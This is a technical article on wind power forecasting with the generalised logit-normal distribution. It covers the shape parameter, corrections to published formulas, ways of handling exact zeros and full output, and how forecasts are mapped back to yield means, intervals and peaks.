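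Whether the objection applies to wind power depends on the forecast horizon. The logit's pattern is the natural one a few minutes ahead, but the case for it is less clear over longer horizons. With Pinson and Madsen's starting values, the spread at 5% of capacity is roughly half the spread at 50%, a ratio closer to the arcsine's 0.44 than to the logit's 0.19. But the arcsine would still assign some probability to impossible values.

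Warton and Hui also recommend plotting the fitted model's residuals against its fitted values, a check that works for any transformation. In the leaf data, the residuals fanned out when the model used raw proportions, less so after the arcsine transformation, and showed no pattern after the logit. Warton and Hui consider this plot more important than a test for normality, because linear models tolerate non-normal errors better than unequal variances. Normality matters more to a forecaster who needs full predictive distributions, since the tails of the forecast depend on it.

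### Adding a shape parameter

The logit, probit and arcsine all treat the two bounds as mirror images, but a turbine does not. Its output grows gradually after the cut-in speed, and its controls then stop the growth rather abruptly at the rated speed. The generalised logit allows for such a difference with a single extra parameter, ν, which must be positive:

y = ln(x^ν/(1 − x^ν))

This is the ordinary logit of x^ν, and ν = 1 gives the logit itself. Solving for x gives the inverse:

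x = (1 + e^(−y))^(−1/ν)

For the derivative, write y as ν ln x − ln(1 − x^ν). Then

dy/dx = ν/x + νx^(ν−1)/(1 − x^ν) = ν/(x(1 − x^ν))

By the delta method, the spread that becomes constant is proportional to

x(1 − x^ν)/ν

This is largest where its derivative is zero, which happens when 1 − (1 + ν)x^ν = 0, so the peak is at x = (1 + ν)^(−1/ν).

| ν | Output with the largest spread | Spread at x = 0.05, relative to the peak | Spread at x = 0.95, relative to the peak |
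|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.37 | 41% | 13% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 13% | 24% |
| 3.2 | 0.64 | 10% | 30% |

With ν = 3.2, a forecast near full output is about three times as wide as one equally close to zero. Values of ν below 1 reverse the asymmetry. Pierrot and Pinson estimated a ν of 1.39 for the Anholt wind farm, which puts the peak in forecast width at 0.53 of capacity.

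The matching power curve is x = (1 + e^(−(w−c)/s))^(−1/ν), which again gives y = (w − c)/s. The curve is steepest at the output where the spread peaks. When ν is above 1, the curve leaves zero slowly and reaches full power quickly, as expected of a turbine.

### What ν changes at each bound

Close to zero, x^ν is tiny, so 1 − x^ν is almost 1 and

y ≈ ν ln x

The ordinary logit is approximately ln x there, so the shape parameter multiplies it by ν. Close to full output, write x = 1 − u with u small. Then x^ν ≈ 1 − νu, and

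y ≈ −ln(νu) = −ln u − ln ν

The ordinary logit is approximately −ln u, so here ν only shifts it by the constant −ln ν. The following values show both effects:

| x | Logit (ν = 1) | Generalised logit (ν = 3.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 | −14.74 |
| 0.10 | −2.20 | −7.37 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −2.10 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.42 |

A rise in output from 0.01 to 0.10 covers 2.40 units on the logit scale and 7.37 on the generalised logit scale, about three times as many. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 covers 2.40 units on the logit scale and 2.51 on the generalised scale.

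The shift near full output has no effect on the forecasts, because a Gaussian model can offset it by changing its mean, but the rescaling near zero does affect them. For a given σ, the standard deviation of x is roughly σx/ν close to zero and σ(1 − x) close to full output, so raising ν narrows the forecasts at low output and leaves those near capacity almost unchanged.

A model with a larger ν needs a larger σ to describe the same data, because raising ν also stretches the whole scale. Plots in *Application of the Richards function to serum antibody titration* show the matching curve becoming less steep as ν rises. The steepest slope of x against y falls from 0.25 at ν = 1 to 0.15 at ν = 3.2. The σ values of two farms are therefore a poor basis for comparing their uncertainty unless both farms have the same ν.

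At very small values of ν, the transformation approaches another well-known one. Since x^ν is the exponential of ν ln x, it is close to 1 + ν ln x when ν is small. The numerator of the generalised logit then tends to 1 and the denominator is about −ν ln x, so

y ≈ −ln(−ln x) − ln ν

The first term is the log-log transformation. The second grows without limit as ν approaches 0, but it is the same for every x, so the model's mean absorbs it. The inverse of the log-log transformation, x = exp(−e^(−y)), is the Gompertz curve, which biologists use to model growth towards an upper limit.

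*Growth curves*, a page in the manual for the statistics package Genstat, lists the Gompertz curve next to a generalised logistic curve with shape parameter t. For a variable between 0 and 1, the generalised logistic curve is (1 + te^(−z))^(−1/t). The factor t in front of the exponential shifts z, so the curve approaches the Gompertz curve as t goes to 0 without any constant to remove.

At the other extreme, as ν grows, x^ν tends to 0 for any fixed x below 1, and y/ν tends to ln x. With a very large ν, the transformation is therefore close to a scaled logarithm over nearly the whole range and departs from it sharply just below full output. Estimates of ν that drift towards very large values suggest that the upper bound has little influence on the data.

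### Who introduced it, and which formulas are right

The biologist F. J. Richards proposed the asymmetric growth curve in 1959. In the 2010 report, Pinson credits Richards with inspiring the transformation but presents the generalised logit-normal distribution as new. R. Mead had already described it in 1965, in *A Generalised Logit-Normal Distribution*. Pierrot and Pinson (2023), in *On tracking varying bounds when forecasting bounded time series*, credit Mead with introducing it. Pinson's contribution was to apply the distribution to wind power, connect ν with how forecast errors vary with the level of output, and add point masses at 0 and 1. Pinson published the method in a journal in 2012, in *Very short-term probabilistic forecasting of wind power with generalized logit-Normal distributions*.

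Three formulas in the 2010 report need correcting. The report defines the transformation as above but gives its inverse as (1 + e^y)^(−1/ν), where e^y should be e^(−y). With ν = 1, an output of 0.90 transforms to y = 2.20, which the printed inverse converts to 0.10.

The other two errors come from the derivative. The report uses 1/(x^ν(1 − x^ν)) instead of ν/(x(1 − x^ν)), both in the approximation for the variance of y and in the density of x. The two expressions agree only when ν = 1. A density must integrate to 1, but for ν = 3.2 and a very narrow forecast, the printed density integrates to 1.44 if the forecast is centred on 0.5 and to 0.39 if it is centred on 0.9. The density is correct in both Pierrot and Pinson's 2020 paper and Pierrot's thesis.

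The error in the derivative undermines the argument for the transformation in the report. Pinson starts from the relation quoted earlier, in which the standard deviation of x is αm^ν(1 − m^ν), and concludes that the generalised logit with the same ν gives y a constant standard deviation of α. With the correct derivative, the result is

sd(y) ≈ αm^ν(1 − m^ν) · ν/(m(1 − m^ν)) = ανm^(ν−1)

The spread of y is constant only for ν = 1. For ν = 3.2, it is proportional to m^2.2, so it would be about 126 times as large at 90% of capacity as at 10%.

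Another transformation would be needed to stabilise Pinson's relation, and one can find it by integrating 1/(x^ν(1 − x^ν)). For ν = 2 it is

y = −1/x + ½ ln((1 + x)/(1 − x))

For ν below 1, the integral stays finite as x goes to 0, so y still has a lower limit, which the transformation is meant to remove.

The difference matters to anyone who chooses ν by plotting the size of past errors against the forecast. If the errors are largest at 71% of capacity, Pinson's relation gives ν = 2. But the generalised logit with ν = 2 suits errors that peak at 58%, and a peak at 71% requires a ν of about 5.3.

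The misprints probably did not affect Pinson's forecasts at Horns Rev. An inverse with the wrong sign would have turned forecasts of high output into forecasts of low output, and those could not have beaten persistence. According to Pierrot, Pinson chose ν by cross-validation, which compares the forecasts from different values on data held back from the fitting, and so does not need the density. Pierrot and Pinson instead use maximum likelihood, which does need the density, and there the missing factor would distort the estimate. How closely real errors follow x(1 − x^ν)/ν remains an open question. Pierrot only hopes that the transformation weakens the link between variance and mean enough for a constant σ to be a fair assumption.

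## Exact zeros and full output

The logit of exactly 0 or 1 is infinite for every value of ν, so even one such reading makes a least-squares fit impossible unless the forecaster deals with it first.

### How often farms reach the bounds

According to Pinson, readings of exactly 0 or 1 occur because the power curve is flat at both ends and because meters round off values close to a bound.

Single farms reach the bounds more often than whole regions. In *Probabilistic forecasts of wind power generation accounting for geographically dispersed information*, Tastu, Pinson and colleagues (2014) grouped one-hour-ahead forecasts by level and plotted the outcomes for each group. The outcomes were roughly Gaussian after forecasts of 48 to 50% of capacity, but after forecasts of 2 to 4% or 96 to 98% they were much less spread out, and many lay exactly on the nearer bound. The probability of an exact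 zero therefore has to depend on the forecast level.

Shen and colleagues counted zeros and full-output values in half-hourly data from 128 British wind farms for 2020 to 2023, treating anything below 0.5% of capacity as zero and anything above 99.5% as full output. Every farm had zeros in at least 2% of its data, or about a week per year. Most farms had full output in no more than 2% of their data, although a few had it in between 5 and 10%. At most farms, more than 90% of the values lay between the two thresholds.

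The share of observations at full output depends on how capacity is defined. Shen and colleagues scaled each farm's output by its highest value in the training year. A farm producing as much as a restriction allows, but less than that maximum, therefore appears inside the range rather than at its upper bound.

### Clipping and the choice of ε

Clipping is the simplest remedy. The forecaster picks a small threshold ε, replaces every value below ε by ε and every value above 1 − ε by 1 − ε, and then applies the transformation. The transformed series now lies between two finite limits:

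y₀ = ln(ε^ν/(1 − ε^ν)) and y₁ = ln((1 − ε)^ν/(1 − (1 − ε)^ν))

| ε | y₀ and y₁ for ν = 1 | y₀ and y₁ for ν = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.9 and 6.9 | −22.1 and 5.7 |
| 0.005 | −5.3 and 5.3 | −17.0 and 4.1 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 and 4.6 | −14.7 and 3.4 |

When ν = 3.2, half output transforms to −2.1. With ε = 0.001, zero output is 20 units below that value and full output is 8 units above it. Raising ε to 0.01 moves the lower limit by 7.4 units (ν times the logarithm of 10) and the upper limit by 2.3. A large ν therefore makes the treatment of zeros matter more but has little effect on the treatment of full output.

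Wind power forecasters have used thresholds from 0.001 to 0.006:

| Source | Data | ε | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinson, 2010 | Horns Rev, 10-minute | 0.001 | resolution of the measurements |
| Pierrot and Pinson, 2021 | Anholt, 10-minute | 0.004 to 0.006 | cross-validation |
| Pierrot and Pinson, 2023 | Anholt, 10-minute | 0.001 | set in advance |
| Shen and colleagues, 2025 | British farms, half-hourly | 0.005 | set in advance |

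Pinson's rule is that ε should be on the order of the measurement precision, and at most 0.01. At Horns Rev, 0.001 corresponds to 0.16 megawatts. At Anholt, cross-validation gave 0.005 for point forecasts, which is about half the full output of one of the 110 turbines in the data. For probabilistic forecasts, it gave 0.006 with fixed parameters and 0.004 with parameters updated after every reading.

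Other fields clip more coarsely. *Introducing the D‐DAND scale*, which describes a questionnaire for caregivers of people with Dravet syndrome, replaces scores of 0 and 1 with 0.01 and 0.99 before taking logits.

### What a clipped zero does to a least-squares fit

Suppose a wind farm's output falls to zero and recovers: 0.10, 0.05, 0.02, 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10. The forecaster applies the generalised logit with ν = 3.2 and fits an AR(1) model with a constant to the six pairs of successive values.

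| ε | Transformed value of the zero | Fitted weight on the latest value | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −22.1 | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| 0.005 | −17.0 | 0.41 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | −14.7 | 0.48 | 2.1 |

The power data are the same in all three rows, but the fitted weight more than doubles and the error halves. With ε = 0.001, the step from 0.02 to zero covers 9.6 units, compared with 2.9 for the step from 0.05 to 0.02. Least squares uses squared distances, so the steps into and out of the zero dominate the fit.

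These errors also distort forecasts far from the bound because the model has a single σ for all levels. If σ were set to these errors, a forecast centred on half output would have a 90% interval from 0.05 to almost 1.00 with ε = 0.001, and from 0.17 to 0.93 with ε = 0.01.

A real series has many more values in the interior, which weaken the effect. The two Anholt papers allow a rough check because they apply the same adaptive model to the same test period. The average CRPS was 1.06% of capacity with ε = 0.004 and 1.08% with ε = 0.001. Other settings may also have differed, but ε seems unlikely to have mattered much there. It could matter more at a farm with more standstills or a larger ν.

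### Giving less weight to errors near the bounds

Pinson limits the influence of such errors on σ. The method updates the variance after each reading by averaging the old estimate with the newest squared error:

σ̂²(new) = λ* · σ̂²(old) + (1 − λ*) · (y − μ)²

Without any down-weighting, λ* is a constant λ just below 1, known as the forgetting factor. Pinson replaces it by

λ* = 1 − (1 − λ) · 4m(1 − m)

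where m is the forecast on the scale of x. The factor 4m(1 − m) equals 1 at half output, 0.19 at 5% of capacity and 0.04 at 1%. Pinson's reason is that the assumed relation between spread and level may not hold exactly near the bounds, where the transformation magnifies any discrepancy.

At Horns Rev, λ was 0.9996. Suppose the forecast is 0.01 and the outcome is zero, with ν = 3.2 and ε = 0.001. The error is 7.4 units and its square is 54. Without down-weighting, this one reading would add 0.022 to the variance, raising a variance of 0.10 by more than a fifth. With down-weighting, the variance would rise by less than 1%.

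Long calms instead shrink an unweighted estimate of σ, because the clipped series is constant and the errors are close to zero while the farm stands still. The estimate is then too small when the farm starts up again. Down-weighting these observations keeps the estimate nearly constant until the wind returns.

The protection applies to σ but not to the AR weights, which Pinson still estimates by least squares, counting every reading in full apart from the gradual forgetting of old ones. It also depends on the forecast, not the outcome, so a reading of exactly zero after a forecast of 0.30 keeps 84% of its weight. If σ is estimated mostly from the middle of the range, it may not suit forecasts near the bounds.

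The published formulas are worth checking before programming the method. Pinson's report writes the factor with the forecast of y in place of m, which would make the factor −120 for a forecast of −5. Shen and colleagues use a forecast between 0 and 1, which must be what Pinson intended. But their update swaps the two weights so, taken literally, the newest squared error would almost replace the old estimate.

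### Censoring

Clipping changes the data that enter the model, but it does not supply a probability of standstill. A Gaussian forecast for y, mapped back, is a smooth distribution between 0 and 1 with no point mass anywhere. Censoring adds the point masses, here by counting the probability below y₀ as zero output and that above y₁ as full output:

ω₀ = Φ((y₀ − μ)/σ)

ω₁ = 1 − Φ((y₁ − μ)/σ)

Here ω₀ and ω₁ are the probabilities of exactly 0 and exactly 1, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The density between the two limits is unchanged. Tastu and colleagues use the same formulas for a Gaussian on the raw scale, with 0 and 1 as the limits.

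The fixed-parameter model that Pierrot and Pinson fitted at Anholt shows how the formulas behave. It has ν = 1.39, σ² = 0.11 and ε = 0.005, so y₀ is −7.36. If the median forecast is 0.6% of capacity, μ is −7.11 and σ is 0.33, which gives

ω₀ = Φ((−7.36 + 7.11)/0.33) ≈ 0.22

The probability of zero output is 0.2% for a median of 1% of capacity, and about three in a billion for a median of 2%. The point mass therefore grows as the median approaches the bound, which matches the plots by Tastu and colleagues, but the growth is very abrupt.

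The threshold also determines which outputs count as zero. With ε = 0.005, any output below 0.5% of capacity does, so the masses from models with different thresholds are not directly comparable. Point masses also complicate the calibration check. The distribution function jumps at the bounds, so the forecaster has to draw the PIT value of an exact zero at random from within the jump.

Strictly, a censored model calls for a censored likelihood, in which an interior reading contributes its density, a zero contributes ω₀ and a reading at full output contributes ω₁. (Censored regression on an inverted power curve, a rival method, uses the same principle.) Least squares on clipped data instead treats y₀ as an exact observation. If ε = 0.001, ν = 3.2 and the model predicts μ = −25 for a reading of zero, the forecast is correct, but least squares gives an error of 2.9 because the clipped zero lies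 at −22.1.

Pinson acknowledges that least squares is more prone to bias here than maximum likelihood, but found it acceptable on wind power data and easier to implement. An AR model still needs clipping even with a censored likelihood, because past zeros are inputs to later forecasts and must have finite transformed values.

### A zero as a range of values

Medical statisticians have a justification for treating zeros this way. Patients' scores for pain, quality of life or taking medicine as prescribed often lie between 0 and 1 and can reach either end. Lesaffre, Rizopoulos and Tsonaka (2007), in *The logistic transform for bounded outcome scores*, assume that each recorded score is a coarsened version of a hidden score that is strictly between 0 and 1 and has a logit-normal distribution. A recorded zero then means that the hidden score was too small to tell from zero.

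*Improved numerical stability for the bounded integer model* gives a formula of this kind for scores in whole numbers. It divides the real line at cut-points q and sets

P(score = s) = Φ((q₍s+1₎ − μ)/σ) − Φ((q₍s₎ − μ)/σ)

The lowest interval starts at −∞ and the highest ends at +∞, so even the extreme scores have an ordinary probability. For wind power, the interval of a recorded zero runs from −∞ to y₀. Its probability is Φ((y₀ − μ)/σ), which equals ω₀ in the censored model. Under coarsening, a recorded zero means only that the hidden value lies somewhere in this interval, so the hidden value need never be infinite.

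When the variance is the same for all patients, the approach of Lesaffre and colleagues is close to ordinal probit regression, a standard method that also assigns each category an interval of a normal variable. They warn that ignoring unequal variances can heavily bias the estimates. This warning also applies to wind power wherever the spread of y still depends on the level after the transformation.

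Pierrot chose the coarsened-data view "for simplicity" and mentioned point masses as an alternative. In estimation, Pierrot and Pinson replace the extreme readings with ε or 1 − ε and then use the ordinary density, which amounts to clipping. They set forecasts beyond the thresholds to 0 or 1.

They also suggest estimating ε together with the other parameters instead of choosing it by cross-validation. The ordinary density would be a poor criterion for this because, at a clipped zero, it contains the derivative of the transformation, which is about ν/ε. Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore adds 2.3 to the log-likelihood for every zero that the model predicts exactly, even though the farm's behaviour is the same. The interval probabilities avoid this artefact.

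### Truncation

In the Anholt example, where 22% of the probability lies below y₀, truncation would multiply the interior density by 1.29 and give a standstill zero probability. Censoring leaves the interior density unchanged. Shen and colleagues stress this difference.

Pierrot and Pinson explain that truncation applies when values beyond the bound never enter the record, while censoring applies when they enter it with their exact size unknown. Truncation would suit a forecaster who had deleted all standstills and wanted forecasts only for a running farm. It is wrong for a complete series, because zeros occur there.

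Neither describes a farm whose upper limit has dropped, for instance because the operator has ordered a reduction. Pierrot and Pinson assume that a drop in the upper limit squeezes the whole distribution into a smaller range instead of cutting off its top.

### Separately modelled masses

The most flexible remedy is a mixture with free point masses:

x is 0 with probability ω₀, 1 with probability ω₁, and otherwise follows a generalised logit-normal distribution

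The forecaster models ω₀ and ω₁ separately, for example as functions of recent output, and fits μ and σ to the interior readings alone. The zeros then no longer distort σ, but the forecaster must still clip past zeros used as inputs. Pinson starts from this general form and derives the censored model by letting μ and σ determine the masses.

The terminology varies. Shen and colleagues use "censoring" for the mixture whose masses are free parameters, and "inflated" normal for the distribution whose masses are derived from μ and σ.

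Free masses address the main objection to censoring, which is that a single Gaussian has to fit both the interior and the masses, although the two arise differently. Output in the interior follows the smooth part of the power curve, but a turbine stops altogether once the wind falls below the cut-in speed. A slight lull can therefore bring a farm at 2% of capacity to a standstill, yet the Anholt model gives this drop almost no probability. Widening σ to allow for it makes the interior forecasts too wide. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that boundary values may violate the Gaussian assumption even after the transformation. They suspect that this makes their adaptive updates less effective near the bounds, and they leave better handling of such values to future research.

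Censoring has the advantage of needing no extra parameters. μ and σ determine the probability masses at zero and full output, so the masses change with the forecast automatically. A mixture has to learn this dependence from the data, which can be scarce. A farm that spends 2% of a year at full output provides about 350 half-hourly readings there, but they come in runs and may represent only a few dozen windy spells. The mixture's two extra sets of parameters could easily overfit those spells.

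That makes censoring the more sensible choice at the upper bound for most British farms. The choice is less clear at the lower bound, particularly for farms whose turbines often stand still. Neither Pinson nor Shen and colleagues compared free masses with censored ones, so the benefit of the extra parameters is unknown.

It would also be hard to detect from the CRPS. Suppose two forecasts are identical except that one puts 20% of its probability at exactly zero and the other puts that 20% at 0.005, with the rest higher up. If the farm stands still, their scores differ by only 0.18% of capacity. A grid operator who needs the probability of a standstill should therefore compare the forecast probability with how often the farm actually stood still.

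## Mapping the forecast back: shape, mean and intervals

Point masses represent the probabilities of zero and full output. Between these bounds, the model gives a normal distribution for y, which the forecaster must map back to x before a grid operator or trader can use it. Mapping back a quantile of y gives the corresponding quantile of x, but mapping back the mean of y does not generally give the mean of x, and the distribution of x is not normal.

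### The density of x

The transformation is increasing, so output is at or below x exactly when its transform is at or below y(x):

P(X ≤ x) = P(Y ≤ y(x)) = Φ((y(x) − μ)/σ)

The density is the slope of this function. By the chain rule,

f(x) = (1/σ) · φ((y(x) − μ)/σ) · dy/dx

where φ is the standard normal density. The last factor is the Jacobian term. Inserting the derivatives found earlier gives, for the logit,

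f(x) = φ((y − μ)/σ) / (σx(1 − x))

and, for the generalised logit,

f(x) = νφ((y − μ)/σ) / (σx(1 − x^ν))

The Jacobian term is needed because the logit stretches the scale near the bounds. If the normal density is the same at both points, a small interval of x therefore contains about five times as much probability at 95% of capacity as an equally wide one at 50%.

### A worked example

Let y be normal with mean 2 and variance 1, and let ν = 1. The median of y is 2, so the median of x is 1/(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.881. The 5% and 95% quantiles of y are 2 ± 1.645, or 0.355 and 3.645. The inverse transformation maps them to 0.588 and 0.975, the ends of the central 90% interval for x.

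An increasing function preserves order, so no further calculation is necessary. If 5% of the possible values of y lie below 0.355, the same 5% lie below 0.588 on the scale of x. The trader described earlier, who loses three times as much on a shortfall as on a surplus, needs the 25% quantile, which is 1.33 for y and 0.790 for x.

The central 90% interval is symmetric around the median for y but not for x, where it reaches 0.29 below the median and 0.09 above it. A Gaussian on the raw scale could not reproduce this skewness towards the middle of the range. The central interval is also no longer the shortest one with 90% probability. The shortest runs from 0.670 to 0.993 and is 0.32 wide instead of 0.39, but it leaves almost 10% of the probability below it and almost none above. The central interval therefore suits an operator who wants the same 5% risk on each side.

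The mode of x, where its density is highest, is 0.948, although the normal curve for y peaks at 2, which corresponds to the median of x, 0.881. Between the median and the mode, the normal curve drops to 67% of its maximum, but the Jacobian term grows from 9.5 to 20.1, so the density of x rises from 3.8 to 5.4. About 81% of the probability lies below the mode, so a reader who takes the highest point of the plotted curve for the central forecast would expect far too much power.

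### Why the mean does not map back

If y is either 1 or 3 with equal probability, its mean is 2, which maps back to 0.881. But x is then either 0.731 or 0.953, and their mean is 0.842. The inverse curve flattens towards full output, so a drop in y from 2 to 1 reduces power by more than a rise from 2 to 3 increases it.

The normal distribution in the example has the same effect. The mean of x is 0.845, but mapping back the mean of y gives 0.881, which overstates the expected output by 3.6% of capacity. Near zero the curve bends the other way, so mapping back the mean of y gives a forecast that is too low.

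A second-order expansion shows how large the bias is. Write m for the median of x, which is what the shortcut delivers. The second derivative of the inverse, expressed in terms of x, is x(1 − x^ν)(1 − (1 + ν)x^ν)/ν², so

E[X] ≈ m + ½σ² · m(1 − m^ν)(1 − (1 + ν)m^ν)/ν²

For ν = 1 this becomes m + ½σ²m(1 − m)(1 − 2m). The correction is zero at m = (1 + ν)^(−1/ν), where the forecasts are widest, and it moves forecasts on either side towards that level.

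The bias is proportional to σ², so it hardly matters in forecasts ten minutes ahead, where σ² is small. With the values that Pierrot and Pinson estimated at Anholt, σ² = 0.11 and ν = 1.39, it never exceeds 0.5% of capacity. Over several hours, σ² and the bias are both many times larger.

The bias also adds up across farms, because their expected total is the sum of their means, not their medians. If ten farms all had the forecast in the example, summing their medians would overstate their expected total by 36% of one farm's capacity.

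### Ways to compute the mean

Frederic and Lad note in *Two Moments of the Logitnormal Distribution* that the mean of a logit-normal variable has no general closed form, and they compute it by numerical integration. The R package logitnorm (2010) does the same. For μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.5, it gives a mean of 0.638 and a mode of 0.664; the median, 0.646, lies between them.

Numerical integration can be very simple here. Writing g for the inverse transformation, a three-point rule replaces the normal distribution by three values:

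E[X] ≈ ⅔ g(μ) + ⅙ g(μ + √3σ) + ⅙ g(μ − √3σ)

In the example, the three values of x are 0.881, 0.977 and 0.567, and their weighted average is 0.8444. The rule works for any ν, and using more points makes it more accurate. Lau and McSharry considered the computing time for such integrals a disadvantage of the logit, because the mean of a truncated normal distribution has an explicit formula. The rule needs so few evaluations per forecast that this disadvantage is now minor.

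Another approximation, for ν = 1 only, uses the similarity between the logistic function and the normal distribution function. Replacing the first by Φ(y/1.7) gives

E[X] ≈ Φ(μ/√(1.7² + σ²))

Simulation is the most general method. The forecaster draws many values of y, maps each one back and averages the results. The standard deviation of x in the example is 0.125, so 10,000 draws give the mean with a standard error of about 0.1% of capacity. Simulation takes more computation than necessary for a one-step forecast from a Gaussian model, but it also works for models whose forecasts several steps ahead are no longer normal.

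For some parameter values the exact mean is known, which provides a test of all these methods. Pirjol (2026), in *The logistic-normal integral and the moments of the logistic-normal distribution*, gives a recursion that is equivalent to

M(μ + σ²) = 1 − e^(−μ − σ²/2) · M(μ)

where M(μ) is the mean of x for a fixed σ². By symmetry M(0) is ½, so the recursion gives the mean whenever μ is a whole multiple of σ². For σ² = 1, the first step gives M(1) = 1 − ½e^(−1/2) = 0.6967, and the second gives M(2) = 1 − 0.6967 · e^(−3/2) = 0.8445. (Pirjol also prints a formula that sums all the steps, but the exponent in its last term is wrong, and it would give 0.961.)

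| Method | μ = 2, σ² = 1 | μ = 4, σ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping back the mean of y | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| Second-order correction | 0.841 | 0.948 |
| Normal approximation | 0.845 | 0.936 |
| Three-point rule | 0.844 | 0.926 |
| Exact | 0.845 | 0.932 |

The second-order correction slightly overshoots in the first case and removes only two thirds of the bias in the second. It is safe for forecasts a few steps ahead, but the other methods take little more work.

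Statisticians have also derived infinite series for the mean, but these can fail when σ² is small. Holmes, Arps and Reale (2026), in *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution*, tested one with μ = 1. It was accurate for σ² from 1 down to 0.01. For σ² = 0.001 it needed 1,136 terms, but the calculation broke down before then, giving 0.668 instead of 0.731 after 700 terms. They propose approximating the logistic function by a sum of exponentials, which they found faster than R's standard numerical integration. Pirjol instead rearranges the series and, for σ below 0.1, interpolates between the exactly known values. A wind power forecaster can avoid the problem by using the median, which is practically equal to the mean when σ² is that small.

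Point masses barely affect any of this, since censoring changes the mean by at most ε.

### Median or mean?

The right point forecast depends on how its user will measure errors. The median minimises the expected absolute error. Raising a forecast slightly reduces the error for every outcome above it and increases the error by the same amount for every outcome below it, so raising it helps until half the probability lies on each side. The mean minimises the expected squared error. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so a long tail shifts the best forecast towards it. Following this rule, Pinson used the median to compute the mean absolute error at Horns Rev and the mean to compute the root mean square error.

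The differences in the example are large enough to change a ranking of models:

| Point forecast | Value | Mean absolute error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.881 | 0.090 | 0.130 |
| Mean | 0.845 | 0.095 | 0.125 |
| Mode | 0.948 | 0.110 | 0.162 |

All three rows come from the same predictive distribution. Mapping back the mean of y and then reporting only the root mean square error puts the transformed model at a disadvantage against a Gaussian model on the raw scale, whose mean and median are the same.

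### How the shape depends on μ and σ

When ν = 1, changing the sign of μ mirrors the density, so a forecast around 0.2 looks like a reversed forecast around 0.8. When σ is small, the density is close to a normal curve. As σ grows, it first becomes skewed and then piles up near the bounds.

Frederic and Lad plotted three logit-normal densities that all have a mean of 0.6. The medians, intervals and peaks below follow from the parameters they used:

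| σ | μ | Median | Central 90% interval | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.453 | 0.611 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.509 | 0.625 | 0.24 to 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 2.5 | 0.779 | 0.685 | 0.03 to 0.99 | 0.004 and 0.999 |

With σ = 2.5, the distribution gives a 19% probability to outputs above 95% of capacity and 7% to outputs below 5%. As σ grows without bound while the mean stays at M, the variance approaches its maximum of M(1 − M), and the forecast approaches a distribution with only two outcomes, full output with probability M and zero output with probability 1 − M.

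Frederic and Lad warn that statisticians who choose a large σ² to express ignorance are making the strong claim that the value is probably close to 0 or 1. The same warning applies to a forecaster who increases σ to be cautious. A larger σ spreads the probability more evenly on the scale of y, but on the scale of x it eventually moves probability from the middle towards 0 and 1.

### Finding the peaks

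At a peak, the slope of ln f is zero. Apart from a constant, ln f is the sum of the logarithm of the Jacobian term and −(y − μ)²/(2σ²). The slope of the first part is

((1 + ν)x^ν − 1) / (x(1 − x^ν))

and the slope of the second is −(y − μ)/σ² times dy/dx, which is ν/(x(1 − x^ν)). Setting the sum to zero and cancelling the common denominator leaves

y = μ + σ²((ν + 1)x^ν − 1)/ν

where y is the transform of x. The equation usually has to be solved numerically. For ν = 1 it becomes ln(x/(1 − x)) = μ + σ²(2x − 1), which Frederic and Lad trace to Johnson's 1949 paper. In the worked example the right-hand side is 2x + 1, and both sides equal 2.90 at x = 0.948.

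The equation has either one solution or three, apart from borderline cases. With three solutions, the density has two peaks with a trough between them. Take ν = 1 and μ = 0. Both sides are then zero at x = ½, so the centre is always a solution. The left side is a curve whose slope is smallest there, at 4, and the right side is a straight line with slope 2σ². If σ² is at most 2, the line is never steeper than the curve and the two meet only at the centre. If σ² exceeds 2, the line rises above the curve just to the right of the centre. The curve goes to infinity at x = 1, so it must cross the line again. By symmetry the same happens on the left, so the density has a peak on each side and a trough at the centre.

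For other values of ν, one can write the equation in terms of x^ν. The same comparison of slopes shows that two peaks are possible only if

σ² > 4ν/(1 + ν)

This limit is 2 for ν = 1, 2.33 for ν = 1.39 (estimated at Anholt), and 3.05 for ν = 3.2 (chosen by Pinson at Horns Rev).

A variance above the limit is not sufficient, because μ must also be close enough to the centre. For ν = 1 the condition is

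|μ| < σ²s − ln((1 + s)/(1 − s)), with s = √(1 − 2/σ²)

If a forecast is normal on the logit scale with variance σ² = 4, its density on the original scale has two peaks when the median is between 0.26 and 0.74. With the same variance and a median of 0.9, the density has a single peak, close to full output.

### At the bounds

The interior density falls to zero at both bounds, however large σ is. Near x = 0, the Jacobian term grows like 1/x, or approximately e^(−y/ν). The logarithm of the density therefore contains −y/ν, which rises as y goes to −∞, and −(y − μ)²/(2σ²), which falls. The quadratic term eventually falls faster than the linear term rises, so the density goes to zero. Near x = 1, the Jacobian term grows like e^y, which adds only a linear term y to the log density, so the quadratic term again drives the density to zero.

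A beta density is proportional to x^(a−1)(1 − x)^(b−1), so it goes to infinity as x approaches zero if a is below 1. If b is also above 1, the density falls all the way from zero to full output, a natural shape for a farm in very light wind. Frederic and Lad note that no logit-normal density has this shape.

For wind power the difference is smaller than it seems, because the density's drop to zero can occur below the clipping threshold. With a median of 0.05, σ² = 4 and ν = 1, the density has its only peak at 0.00097 and falls from there on. Clipping at ε = 0.001 moves all the probability to the left of that peak into the point mass at zero, so the remaining density only declines, much like the beta density. When σ² is small, the peak lies well inside the range and the two families look alike.

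### What happens over longer horizons

The variance of a forecast for y grows with the horizon. The growth is simplest for a random walk, in which each value equals the last one plus an independent error. This is persistence on the transformed scale. After h steps, σ² is h times the variance of one step. The following table uses a step variance of 0.11, the value from Anholt, with ν = 1 and a farm that starts at half output:

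| Horizon | σ² | Central 90% interval | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.11 | 0.37 to 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1 hour | 0.66 | 0.21 to 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 3 hours 10 minutes | 2.09 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.32 and 0.68 |
| 6 hours | 3.96 | 0.04 to 0.96 | 0.02 and 0.98 |
| 24 hours | 15.84 | 0.001 to 0.999 | closer to 0 and 1 than any usual ε |

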